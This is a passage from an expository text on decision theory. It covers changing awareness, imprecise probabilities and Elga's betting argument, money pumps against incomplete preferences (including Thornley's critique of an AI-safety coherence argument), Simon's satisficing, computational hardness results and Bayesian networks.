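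In Binmore's account, the agent imagines every course that events might take, asks what it would then believe, and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. It has a single set of starting probabilities only after doing this. The only use of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, is then to save the agent from having to remember all the answers. Scientists cannot follow this procedure, because they cannot guess what possibilities their successors will take seriously.

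This is partly Binmore's reconstruction, based on a summary of Savage's views that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957 and on the story that Savage revised his answers to Allais's problem after learning that they were inconsistent. But the reconstruction explains why Savage might have valued consistency. An agent who has adjusted conflicting judgements has used more of what it knows than one who just picks numbers that obey the axioms.

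Binmore argues that in a large world, consistency may not be worth what we would have to give up for it. Physicists know that quantum theory and relativity conflict, but they keep both because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain. He compares people who apply Savage's axioms everywhere to flat-earthers who use Euclid's geometry for the whole globe. The angles of a small triangle on the ground add up to almost exactly 180 degrees, but those of a very large one can add up to much more.

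A defender of expected utility could answer that physicists are still looking for a theory without the conflict, as Binmore acknowledges. His example shows that an agent may reasonably tolerate inconsistency for a time, but not that the agent should be content with it. Binmore himself would keep expected utility as a modelling tool and give up only the claim that it is the one rational way to decide in every situation.

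### Possibilities that come to mind later

*Large Worlds* (2017), a chapter by Simon Huttegger, quotes an extreme example from Richard Price, who wrote an appendix to Bayes's essay on probability. Price imagined a person who has just come into the world and watches the sun set for the first time, with no idea whether it will return or what else might happen. Huttegger examines models in which the list of possibilities can change during learning.

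In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a model of this kind for decision theory. Suppose a driver gives a clear road a probability of 0.6 and a traffic jam a probability of 0.4, and then realises that a burst water main might have closed the road. Under their rule, the old probabilities keep their ratio. If the closure gets a probability of 0.1, the other two share the remaining 0.9 and become 0.54 and 0.36. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it reverses an ordinary Bayesian revision. If the driver later learns that the road is open, Bayes' rule divides 0.54 and 0.36 by 0.9 and restores 0.6 and 0.4. Karni and Vierø's rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

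In Karni and Vierø's model, a state assigns an outcome to every act. The commuter's original table has this form, with two acts and two outcomes giving 2² = 4 states. If the commuter thinks of a third act, cycling, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state divides in two. If the commuter instead thinks of a third outcome, such as being stranded halfway, there are 3² = 9 states, five of them new.

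*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2016) extends Savage's theorem to agents when the states and outcomes they conceive of change. Each state the agent has in mind is a set of underlying objective states, much as Savage's small-world states are sets of grand-world states. In one example, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island may never think of a tsunami, or may think of one without considering which direction it might come from.

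Dietrich proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy six axioms maximises expected utility at every stage and, when its awareness changes, preserves the ratios between the probabilities of unaffected events, as in Karni and Vierø's rule. The agent's utilities for unaffected outcomes change only in scale. The theorem also requires enough events whose probabilities never change, which Dietrich interprets as objective risks. When awareness is fixed, the six axioms reduce to Savage's.

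The agent may have only finitely many states in mind at any one time, which Savage's P6 does not allow. The theorist still has the full list of states, as in models with a universal state space. Dietrich also finds that, in general, no choice of scales removes all changes in utility, whereas Karni and Vierø's agents revise only their probabilities.

These rules seem reasonable when the new possibility is unrelated to the old ones, but sometimes it bears on them. Suppose a commuter finds the station platform empty at eight in the morning, and gives a probability of 0.6 to the trains being cancelled and 0.4 to their running. The commuter then realises that today might be a public holiday, when trains run but few people travel. If the commuter divides "the trains run" into a working-day case and a holiday case, the ratio rule keeps the total probability of those two cases at 0.4. That seems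 wrong, because a holiday would explain the empty platform without any cancellations.

Suppose instead that the holiday counts as a new case, with a probability of 0.5. The ratio rule then gives 0.3 to cancelled trains and 0.2 to trains running on a working day, so the probability that the trains run rises to 0.7. This result is more sensible, but it assumes that "the trains run" used to mean "the trains run on a working day". Nothing in the commuter's earlier thinking settles whether the phrase meant this, because the commuter had not thought of holidays.

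A defender of the ratio rule could tell the commuter to go back to the probabilities held before reaching the platform, revise them to include the possibility of a holiday, and then update on the empty platform using Bayes' rule. This may well give a good answer, but the commuter has to reconstruct an earlier state of mind, and the ratio rule no longer applies to the probabilities the commuter held when the thought of a holiday occurred.

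Binmore raises the objection in a general form by asking whether an agent might reasonably think one event more likely than another, then reverse this opinion when the list of possibilities changes. The reversal would be irrational in someone who had examined all possible information in advance, but a surprise may give anyone else good reason to reconsider possibilities they had barely explored.

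Binmore proposes that, just after a surprise, an agent keep the old probabilities and assign ranges to the newly described events. "The trains run on a holiday" falls within "the trains run", which has a probability of 0.4, and contains no possible event that the commuter had already considered, so its probability ranges from 0 to 0.4. The commuter values bets on it using an average of the two limits. This avoids inventing a probability for the new possibility. But it treats the discovery as a division of an old event, so the probability that the trains run remains 0.4 until the commuter reconsiders it.

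### Checking a small world from inside

An agent can test a small world without considering the whole grand world, most simply by changing the prize. If the agent's bets imply that rain has a probability of 2/3 when the prize is an umbrella but 1/2 when it is cash, at least one of the prizes gives a misleading probability.

Two different prizes can give the same wrong probability. Suppose Jones thinks heavy inflation has a probability of 0.5, and any sum of money would be worth half as much to him if it happened. A bet that pays $1,000 if there is heavy inflation is then worth half as much to him as one that pays $1,000 if there isn't, so his choices suggest a probability of 1/3. Any other sum of money gives the same result. Using a car as the prize might reveal the error, but only if Jones or the theorist thinks of it.

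Savage's formula can also show how large an error might be. It implies that the ratio of q(rain) to q(dry) is the ratio of the true probabilities multiplied by the ratio of the prize's value in rain to its value in dry weather. Suppose the agent's choices suggest a probability of 2/3 for rain, a ratio of 2. If the prize is worth between 0.9 and 1.1 times as much in rain as in dry weather, the true ratio lies between 2/1.1 and 2/0.9, and the true probability between about 0.645 and 0.690. The agent needs only a rough idea of how the prize's value varies. That is still an opinion about the grand world, but a much less demanding one than Savage feared. If the same act is best at every probability in that range, the small world is good enough for the decision.

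This comes close to Joyce's standard for relying on a simplified table. People can be justified in believing that the full table would give the same answer, even if they haven't worked through it. Past success can help justify this belief, and Binmore does not object to statisticians who choose starting probabilities because similar ones have worked well in similar problems.

None of this helps with a possibility the agent has never conceived of. The agent cannot offer a bet on it, include it in a larger table, or estimate how much it might change the value of a prize. A good record is evidence that such surprises have been rare or harmless, but only for problems like those in the record. Extra effort would not have prevented some surprises. Binmore gives the example of Isaac Newton, whom nobody blames for failing to consider that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add up. Newton's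 mechanics had an excellent record, but all of it came from bodies moving far more slowly than light.

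## The case for ranges of probability and incomplete preferences

The range of probabilities for rain in the umbrella example reflected doubt about the value of the prize, and an exact probability could still lie inside that range. But some philosophers and economists hold that a rational agent may have no exact probability. Levi, in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, complained that Bayesians often confuse a rough measurement of an exact probability with an indeterminate judgement. Only the first is compatible with their ideal of an exact probability for everything.

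Theorists represent such a judgement by replacing the agent's single probability function with a set of such functions, which Levi called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact probabilities. The agent thinks rain more likely than snow if every member does, and has no settled view if they disagree.

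### One bet and three rules

Suppose a bet costs 4 and pays 10 if a certain event happens. If the event has probability p, the expected gain is 10p − 4. For an agent whose credal set gives the event every probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected gain ranges from −1 to 2, while refusing the bet is worth 0 whatever the probability. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* defines several rules for such cases, including these three.

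- Maximin: Choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. The agent refuses, because 0 is better than −1.
- Maximax: Choose the option whose highest expected utility is highest. The agent accepts, because 2 is better than 0.
- E-admissibility: Any option is permissible if at least one probability function in the set ranks it first or joint first. The agent may accept, since the bet is worth 1 at a probability of 0.5, or refuse, since it is worth −1 at 0.3.

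Maximin can select an option that E-admissibility forbids. Suppose an agent must choose between a ticket that pays 10 if the event happens, a ticket that pays 10 if it does not, and a certain 4.5. The tickets' lowest expected values are 3 and 4, so maximin selects the certain 4.5. But at any given probability the tickets' expected values add up to 10, so at least one ticket is worth 5 or more. E-admissibility therefore forbids the 4.5, because no probability in the range makes it the best option.

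### Evidence that supports no exact number

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) rejects credal sets but gives one of the best examples in their favour. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should an onlooker be that the next object will also be toothpaste? No relevant statistics exist, and no symmetry favours a probability of one half. Unlimited computing power would not make the question easier.

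Joyce, whom Elga quotes, thinks exact degrees of belief are psychologically unrealistic, but he also rejects them here because he holds that a spread of probabilities is the proper response to unspecific evidence. The philosopher Mark Kaplan makes the same point about completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his complaint that completeness "imposes the wrong regulative ideal", because an agent who satisfied it would not be giving the evidence its due. If Kaplan is right, it would be a mistake even for an ideal agent to assign an exact probability for the toothpaste.

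Joyce also distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and a second coin, which may be biased either way, has never been tossed. An orthodox agent may give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, although the evidence about the first is much weightier. A credal set can represent this difference by giving heads the single probability 0.5 for the first coin and a wide range of probabilities for the second.

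The orthodox agent can also represent the difference between the coins, by how much new evidence changes each probability. If the agent begins by treating every possible bias as equally likely, one more head raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to about 0.505 for the first coin, but a single head raises it from 0.5 to 0.667 for the second. The encyclopedia accepts this but notes that this difference in response cannot justify preferring to bet on the first coin.

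Many people have such preferences. In an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". No exact probabilities fit both preferences, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse. Maximin fits both, because the lowest probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". This doesn't prove that people reason with credal sets. The encyclopedia mentions a rival explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet has an advantage. Some experiments have also found the pattern less common than usually thought.

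Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that choosing an exact probability without evidence is itself irrational. They imagine a poster for a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". Someone who has never heard either word can't say how probable it is that all cydophines are abordites. That person could choose one half as a seemingly neutral value, but could just as well divide the probability equally among four ways the two classes might be related (either might include the other, they might be separate, or they might be logically independent).

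In a higher-stakes example from Gilboa and colleagues, a government must decide whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons, and its experts disagree about the probability. Suppose the government should attack if the probability is 90% but keep the peace if it is 20%. It would be hard to defend a war by saying that the government had to pick some number and picked 90%. Gilboa and colleagues suggest either keeping the peace by default or preparing for the worst case. They admit that neither is perfectly rational, since the default resembles a mere bias towards the status quo and the worst-case rule violates Savage's P2. They think there may be no perfectly rational choice, and that an agent must sometimes trade consistency against justification.

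Their argument is convincing about the 90%, but choosing a range to replace it also takes judgement. The only obviously neutral range runs from 0 to 1, and an agent who starts there may never learn anything. Suppose some evidence is ten times as probable if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a range from 0.1 to 0.9 becomes a range from about 0.53 to about 0.99. But a range from 0 to 1 stays the same, because its endpoints do not move and the probabilities between them still fill it. Rinard rejects the range from 0 to 1 partly for this reason in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*. Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, maintains that a large class of credal sets avoids the problem. An agent who uses a narrower range can learn, but needs a reason to end it at 0.1 rather than 0.05.

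### Elga's two bets

Elga's case against credal sets concerns action. He imagines offering an agent two bets, one immediately after the other, on some proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

The agent knows that both bets are coming, cares only about money, values every dollar equally and will not change its opinion of H in the meantime. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, and refusing both gains nothing. A rational agent need not accept both, since someone confident of rain expects to gain more from B alone. But Elga holds that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both.

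An agent with an exact probability p for H will never refuse both bets. Bet A has an expected gain of 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6, and bet B has an expected gain of 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions. For an agent whose probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8, however, the expected gain ranges from −5 to 12.5 for A and from −7.5 to 10 for B. If E-admissibility applies to each bet separately, this agent may refuse A and may then refuse B.

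Elga considers several ways to prevent this. The agent could bet according to the midpoint of its range, 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to the agent. He thinks this defeats the purpose of having a range, because evidence too vague to support an exact probability should not support an exact price either. Another proposal is that refusing A removes the probabilities below 0.6 from the agent's set, so that the agent will accept B. But then a person who chose to wear a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain without any new evidence.

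The agent might instead refuse A while planning to accept B. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting B has the same consequences whether she has just turned down A or was never offered it, so he concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept B in one case but not the other. If Sally doesn't mind breaking her plans, he sees no more reason for a rule against breaking plans than for one against breaking mirrors.

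### Looking ahead and refusing both

Several philosophers answered that an agent who follows maximin and thinks ahead will accept both bets. After accepting A, it will accept B, because both bets together secure $5, while A alone has a lowest expected gain of −$5. After refusing A, it will refuse B, because B's lowest expected gain is −$7.50. The agent can work this out at the start, so its first choice is between $5 and nothing. This reasoning works for any range that includes probabilities both above and below 0.4, so the exact ends of the range hardly matter.

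In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that maximin escapes his argument, but noted that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. A puzzle by Roger White, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can show how. Suppose a friend writes "all cydophines are abordites" on one side of a fair coin and "not all cydophines are abordites" on the other. The friend puts the true sentence on the heads side and hides which side is heads. A bet that wins 3 on heads and loses 2 on tails has an expected gain of 0.5.

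The friend tosses the coin, and it shows "all cydophines are abordites". The coin has landed heads if and only if that sentence is true, so for an agent who knows nothing about cydophines, the probability of heads changes from 0.5 to a range from 0 to 1. The bet's lowest expected gain is now −2, so a maximin agent refuses it. Seeing the other sentence would have had the same effect. An agent who foresaw this would pay anything up to 0.5 to be able to bet without looking at the coin.

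Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, raises a different objection to the maximin reply. The reply assumes that agents can predict what they will do when offered B, but she thinks people without exact probabilities typically cannot. They accept or refuse many bets on a whim, and might answer differently if the bookmaker lost the betting slips and asked again five minutes later. Yet they would not refuse both of Elga's bets. She argues that a good theory must explain why their behaviour is erratic in general but orderly in this case, and that rules about plans or sequences of actions are better suited to explaining this than maximin.

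This is a serious problem for maximin as a description of real people. Someone who defends it only as a standard can reply that an ideal agent would not bet on a whim. But such an agent does not resemble the undecided people credal sets were meant to represent.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reject Elga's assumptions as too strong. According to the encyclopedia, they defend rules that merely permit an agent to refuse both bets. Elga admits that he has no further argument against this and can only ask readers to imagine such an agent vividly. His example of Sally also makes his position harder to defend. If the earlier offer of A is irrelevant to her choice about B, refusing B after refusing A is no worse than refusing B alone, which E-admissibility permits. Sally gives up a sure $5 by refusing both, but it is hard to say which refusal was the mistake.

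### Options without a ranking

An agent with a credal set may also have incomplete preferences. E-admissibility permits the agent to accept or decline the bet that costs 4, but the agent is not indifferent by Savage's test, in which a small bonus would settle the choice for an indifferent agent. If the price fell to 3.9, the expected gain would range from −0.9 to 2.1, and either choice would still be permissible. Similarly, someone may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not help them decide.

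Incomplete preferences do not yield exact numbers, so Kaplan proposed considering every way of filling in the missing preferences that satisfies the axioms. Each completion yields its own probabilities and utilities, and the whole collection of these represents the agent.

The usual argument that a rational agent must have complete preferences is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. Suppose the owner of the egg and a dollar can swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. The owner does not rank the album against the egg, with or without the dollar, so might make both trades and end up a dollar poorer.

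The philosopher Elliott Thornley discusses this example in a critique of a common argument in AI safety. According to that argument, theorems show that an agent must behave like an expected-utility maximiser or risk pursuing dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents would avoid such strategies, the argument continues, so they would maximise expected utility. Thornley replies that no theorem shows this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey do not mention dominated strategies. Arguments about bets that guarantee a loss constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

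The remaining arguments are money pumps, which rely on further assumptions and are not theorems. Thornley points out that the owner of the egg need not make both trades. The owner can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down, and so would keep the album after giving up the egg and the dollar. Thornley argues that this policy blocks every money pump against incomplete preferences, without ever requiring agents to act against a preference, if they have transitive strict preferences, know which trades are coming and can predict their own choices.

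Critics answer that the policy treats identical choices differently, as in Elga's example of Sally. It allows an owner who has always had the album to swap it for the egg, but not an owner who used to have the egg and a dollar. An agent with exact probabilities and utilities may also need to plan ahead, but it never has to rule out a choice that its own ranking permits at the time. The objection is a good one against calling the policy a requirement of rationality, because the dollar is gone by the second trade and, by their own preferences, the owner gains nothing by refusing the egg. It is less effective against Thornley's claim about what advanced agents will be like, because an agent that had the policy from the start would avoid the loss whether or not it could justify each refusal separately.

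Another answer is that an agent with gaps in its preferences has reason to fill them. Suppose an agent is torn between two ways of valuing things. One trade gains 3 on the first way and loses 1 on the second, and a later trade does the reverse. If the agent refuses every trade on which the two ways disagree, it gains nothing, whereas accepting both trades would gain it 2 on each. Giving the two ways equal weight would solve the problem, and using those weights for every choice would make the agent's preferences complete. But Thornley's policy also solves it. An agent that turns down the first trade has given up the chance to gain 2 on both ways of valuing, so under the policy it may not end with nothing and must accept the second trade. The agent can therefore avoid the loss without fixed weights.

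### The edges of a range

Replacing an exact probability with a range still requires two exact numbers, one for each end of the range. Rinard (2017), in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, asks how confident someone should be of finding a four-leaf clover tomorrow. No exact probability seems right, but a range must have an exact upper end, and 0.0001 seems as arbitrary as 0.00009. Credal sets with gaps have the same problem, because they still have exact upper and lower limits.

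The ends of a range can also fix exact prices. If a ticket pays 10 when an event happens, an agent that uses maximin with a probability range from 0.3 to 0.6 will buy it at any price below 3 and refuse it at any price above 3. Elga thought it strange for vague evidence to determine that a ticket is worth exactly $45, and a price of exactly 3 seems no less strange. E-admissibility lets the agent either buy or refuse at any price from 3 to 6, but the cut-offs at 3 and 6 are still exact.

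Vaguer models are meant to soften these limits. Rinard considers coins with known chances of landing heads. A coin with a 0.7 chance is clearly more likely to land heads than a person is to find the clover, and a coin with no chance is not, but there seems to be no exact point at which the answer changes. One proposal treats each function in the credal set as an acceptable way of making a vague opinion precise. The person is then definitely more confident in heads if all the functions rank it as more likely, and the matter is indeterminate if the functions disagree. This still draws a sharp line between definite and indeterminate cases.

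A theorist could add borderline cases around that line, then borderline cases around those, and so on for ever. A sharp line would still separate the coins that are clear cases at every level from all the others. Letting the comparison be true to a degree between 0 and 1 does not help either, because some exact point must then separate the coins for which it is completely true from those for which it is very slightly less than completely true.

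Rinard concludes that the only escape is to deny that every coin fits into such categories, however many there are. She admits that she has not fully defended this principle. If it is correct, no description of a person's beliefs can be both completely accurate and as specific as possible. She therefore uses ranges as partial descriptions. A theorist might report only that someone would buy the ticket for 2 and refuse it at 7. That can be completely accurate, but it leaves open what the person would do at prices in between, such as 3.

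Lyon (2017) instead interprets credal sets as models, so their defenders can say that the exact endpoints belong to the model and not to the person. Defenders of exact probabilities can say the same about a single number, but a range is a closer model of someone whose opinion is vague between roughly 0.3 and 0.6. With E-admissibility, the range misdescribes this person only when the ticket costs about 3 or about 6. A single probability of 0.45 implies a definite preference at every price except 4.5, so it misdescribes the person at nearly every price between 3 and 6.

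## The case from bounded rationality against expected utility

Herbert Simon based his objection to expected utility on agents' limited time and memory. Credal sets, which help an agent whose evidence is vague, do not help with these limits, because a set of probability functions is harder to store and revise than a single one.

Economists usually treat the available options and their consequences as the limits on a person's choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon added the chooser's own limits. He argued that an animal's computing capacity restricts how it can choose, much as its top speed restricts what it can do.

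In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the idea of bounded rationality to a study of Milwaukee's playgrounds in 1934–5. Two city agencies ran them jointly and seemed to agree on their purpose, but argued constantly over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to Simon's economics textbooks, they should have spent on each until the last dollar brought the same benefit. The managers could not do this, even with a faster calculator, because nobody had measured what a dollar spent on either achieved. One saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, and the other saw it as a place where children played with adult help.

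### Selling a house

Simon's alternative is satisficing. The agent sets a standard for what is good enough, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that meets the standard. Psychologists call this standard an aspiration level. It tends to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

Simon's main example is the sale of a house. A seller who finds $15,000 acceptable need not say how much better $25,000 would be than $16,000 if offers arrive one at a time and the seller must answer each before the next. The seller only has to decide what price to accept. With enough information, a seller can calculate the best price to accept on each day. Simon proved that it equals the expected sale price if the house stays unsold that day and the seller acts optimally afterwards.

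Suppose one offer arrives on each of four days, and each is equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, regardless of earlier offers. A seller who reaches day four must take that day's offer, which is worth $15,000 on average, so $15,000 is the right acceptance price for day three. Half of the possible offers on day three meet that price, and these average $17,000. The expected sale price at the start of day three is therefore 0.5 × 17,000 + 0.5 × 15,000 = $16,000, which becomes the acceptance price for day two. The same reasoning gives an acceptance price of $16,500 for day one and an expected sale price of $16,875 before any offers arrive.

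A satisficing seller might instead start at $15,000, lower the price by $1,000 after each day without a high enough offer, and accept any offer on day four. The table gives the average sale price for both sellers in this market and in a weaker one, where every possible offer is $2,000 lower but neither seller knows it.

| Acceptance prices on days one to three | Expected market | Weaker market |
|---|---|---|
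| Calculated: $16,500, $16,000, $15,000 | $16,875 | $14,313 |
| Satisficing: $15,000, $14,000, $13,000 | $16,469 | $14,875 |

The satisficer loses about $400 if the calculating seller is right about the market and gains about $560 if not. The satisficer's prices happen to be the best possible in the weaker market, and they would do less well with other numbers. A more careful calculating seller would allow for a weak market from the start and revise its probability after each offer. By that seller's own probabilities, no other policy would do better on average, but the seller would need a probability for each kind of market and a longer calculation.

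Simon argued that someone with a fixed acceptance price only has to compare each offer with it, while calculating the best acceptance price takes nearly complete information about all future offers. The economist George Stigler later proposed that people search until the cost of looking further equals the expected gain. Simon had shown that search could fit this pattern, but he objected that people would have to estimate these costs and gains in a situation already too complex for them.

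Satisficing also works without complete preferences. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and accept the first job that meets all three, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. The drawback is that the next job on the list might have been better in every respect.

### Two ways to simplify

Simon thought that decision-makers can either optimise, by finding the best solution to a simplified problem, or find a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general.

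He had used the first approach himself, in work with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth on how much a factory should produce when future sales are uncertain. They assumed that costs were quadratic, meaning that they grow with the square of any mismatch. In a much simpler version of their problem, a factory produces x, sells S, and loses (x − S)². The expected loss is then

(x − average of S)² + variance of S.

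The variance measures how widely sales might vary, and production does not affect it. The factory can therefore ignore everything about the probabilities except average sales, and should produce that amount. This is optimal if costs are quadratic, and otherwise only as good as the quadratic approximation.

Simon used chess as an example of the second approach. He estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. When he looked only for a line of play that led to a clearly won position, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations from each of the two starting positions he tried. This method finds a good move but does not show that it is the best one.

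### How fast the possibilities multiply

The three beliefs "it is snowing", "the trains are running" and "the trains never run when it snows" are inconsistent, although any two of them could be true together. Someone with 138 beliefs could compare all 9,453 pairs and still miss a contradiction of this kind.

A truth table reveals every such contradiction. It has one line for each way the basic propositions could be true or false, and a set of beliefs is consistent if all the beliefs are true on at least one line. The train example has two basic propositions, snow and running trains, so it needs four lines. Each further basic proposition doubles the number of lines.

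Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, calculated how far an ideal computer could get with this method if it had been running since the Big Bang, which he put at 20 billion years ago, and checked each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. It would have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines. A truth table for 138 independent propositions has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Halving the age of the universe would lower the limit by only one proposition. For comparison, Cherniak roughly estimated that a human mind contains about three million elements, including memories, perceptual categories and motor skills.

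His figure applies to one crude method, and modern programs can often settle much larger cases by ruling out many lines at once. But he also points out that, by Church's theorem, no program can always determine whether one statement follows from others once beliefs can contain words such as "all" and "some". A logically omniscient agent would therefore have to do something that no computer could do, however large or fast.

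Gilbert Harman made a similar argument about probabilities in *Change in View* (1986), which Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, examines. Harman considered Jeffrey's rule for revising an opinion when the evidence is itself uncertain. The new probability of a proposition A is

new p(A) = Σ old p(A given E) × new p(E),

where E stands for each combination of the evidence propositions being true or false. With two pieces of evidence, such as a report of snow and a rumour of a strike, the sum has four terms. With n pieces it has 2ⁿ, and an agent who wants to be ready for any evidence must have stored a probability of A for every term. Harman concluded that people mostly do not have degrees of belief, and simply believe things or don't.

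Pollock (2007), in *Probable Probabilities*, counts the numbers in a complete set of probabilities. The probabilities of individual propositions do not determine the probabilities of their combinations. If P has a probability of 0.7 and Q has a probability of 0.6, "P and Q" can have any probability from 0.3 to 0.6. The robot with opinions about 50 propositions therefore needed a probability for every combination of them. For 300 propositions, which Pollock considers far too few for many real problems, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. That is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe, which ranges from 10⁸⁰ to 10⁸⁵.

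### Why faster methods may not exist

These counts don't rule out a cleverer method that avoids the work. Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs more than 10³⁰.

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution fast, even if finding one is slow. Deciding whether a set of beliefs about yes-or-no propositions is consistent is an example, because anyone given a line of the truth table can easily check whether it makes all the beliefs true. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though nobody has proved it.

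Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard in general. The main idea is that we can check whether beliefs are consistent by calculating a probability. Suppose a set of beliefs is built from 138 basic propositions, and a separate fair coin toss decides whether each proposition is true. The probability that all the beliefs are true is then the share of truth-table lines that make every belief true, so it is above zero exactly when the beliefs are consistent. A fast method for calculating every such probability would therefore also be a fast way to check consistency.

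The probability of C is easy to approximate by simulation. If a computer tosses the 138 coins 10,000 times and counts how often C comes out true, the result has about a 95% chance of being within 0.01 of the correct probability. This method can fail for Bayesian inference, which requires the probability of something given the evidence. If the evidence is a billion-to-one coincidence, almost none of the simulated cases will contain it, leaving too few to estimate that probability.

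Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard even to guarantee an error below one half for such conditional probabilities. This is a very weak guarantee, since an answer of one half is never wrong by more than one half. Yet a program that provided it could be used to test whether the beliefs are consistent. We would first use it to estimate the probability of the first basic proposition, given that all the beliefs are true, and mark the proposition as true if the estimate is above one half and false otherwise. If only one of these values is compatible with the beliefs, the correct probability is exactly 1 or 0, so the guarantee ensures the right mark. If both are compatible, either mark will do. We would then do the same for the second proposition, given the beliefs and the first mark, and so on. After 138 estimates, the marks form one line of the truth table, and the beliefs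 are consistent only if this line makes them all true.

The qualification "in general" matters in both theorems. They show that no method is fast for every case unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, but the cases people face may be easier. Millgram makes this reply to Harman and adds that it is very hard to show that a problem has no acceptable approximation, because what counts as acceptable depends on the purpose.

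Giving up probabilities would not remove the difficulty either. Cherniak's example involves no probabilities, and checking plain yes-or-no beliefs for consistency is already NP-hard. Harman wanted people to revise such beliefs by making them more coherent. Millgram argues that measuring coherence, on any plausible account of it, is probably at least as hard as the problem Harman was trying to avoid.

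### Choosing well without calculating

A defender of expected utility can also reply that agents need not perform these calculations, since the rule only specifies which act to choose. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that, by this rule, agents often should not calculate. Suppose turning left is worth 9 and turning right is worth 8, and working this out would take time and effort worth 0.5. Calculating and then turning left is worth only 8.5, so it is better to turn left at once.

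*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* admits that this leaves a puzzle, since an agent who doesn't calculate seems able to choose the best act only by luck. Part of its answer is that people can adjust what they value. Someone who values keeping to a plan can decide once to go to the shop and then go, without weighing at every corner whether to turn back. Habits and obedience to orders save effort in the same way.

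This explains how procedures that need little computation can agree with expected utility once an agent has them, but not how the agent came to have good ones. A soldier who values obedience enough maximises expected utility by following even a disastrous order. If the consequences matter more than obedience, someone still has to find out whether the order is good.

Constructivists, who treat probabilities and utilities as a summary of preferences, can say that the agent need not store any numbers. But the agent's preferences must still be consistent, and checking this gets harder as the number of options grows.

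### Storing exact probabilities cheaply

Realists, who think the numbers describe something in the mind, have a different reply to the combinatorial arguments. Pollock's count assumes that any proposition might bear on any other in any way, but most do not. Suppose snow makes both train failures and traffic jams more likely, but neither affects the other directly. A traffic jam is then a sign of snow, and so of a train failure, but someone who already knows whether it is snowing learns nothing about the trains from the traffic.

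The commuter can store all of this in five numbers. Suppose snow has a probability of 0.1, the trains fail with probability 0.55 in snow and 0.05 otherwise, and the road jams with probability 0.75 in snow and 0.25 otherwise. The probability of a train failure is still 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1, and the probability of a jam is still 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.3. But the probability of both is now 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0525, instead of the 0.03 in the table where they were independent.

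A full table for the same three propositions needs seven numbers, because the eight probabilities must sum to 1. The reduction is small here but grows quickly with the number of variables. A full table for 30 yes-or-no variables needs 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 numbers. If each variable depends directly on at most three others, it needs at most one number for each of their 2³ = 8 combinations, so 30 × 8 = 240 numbers are enough. These 240 numbers determine all of the billion-plus probabilities exactly. Computer scientists call such a model a Bayesian network.

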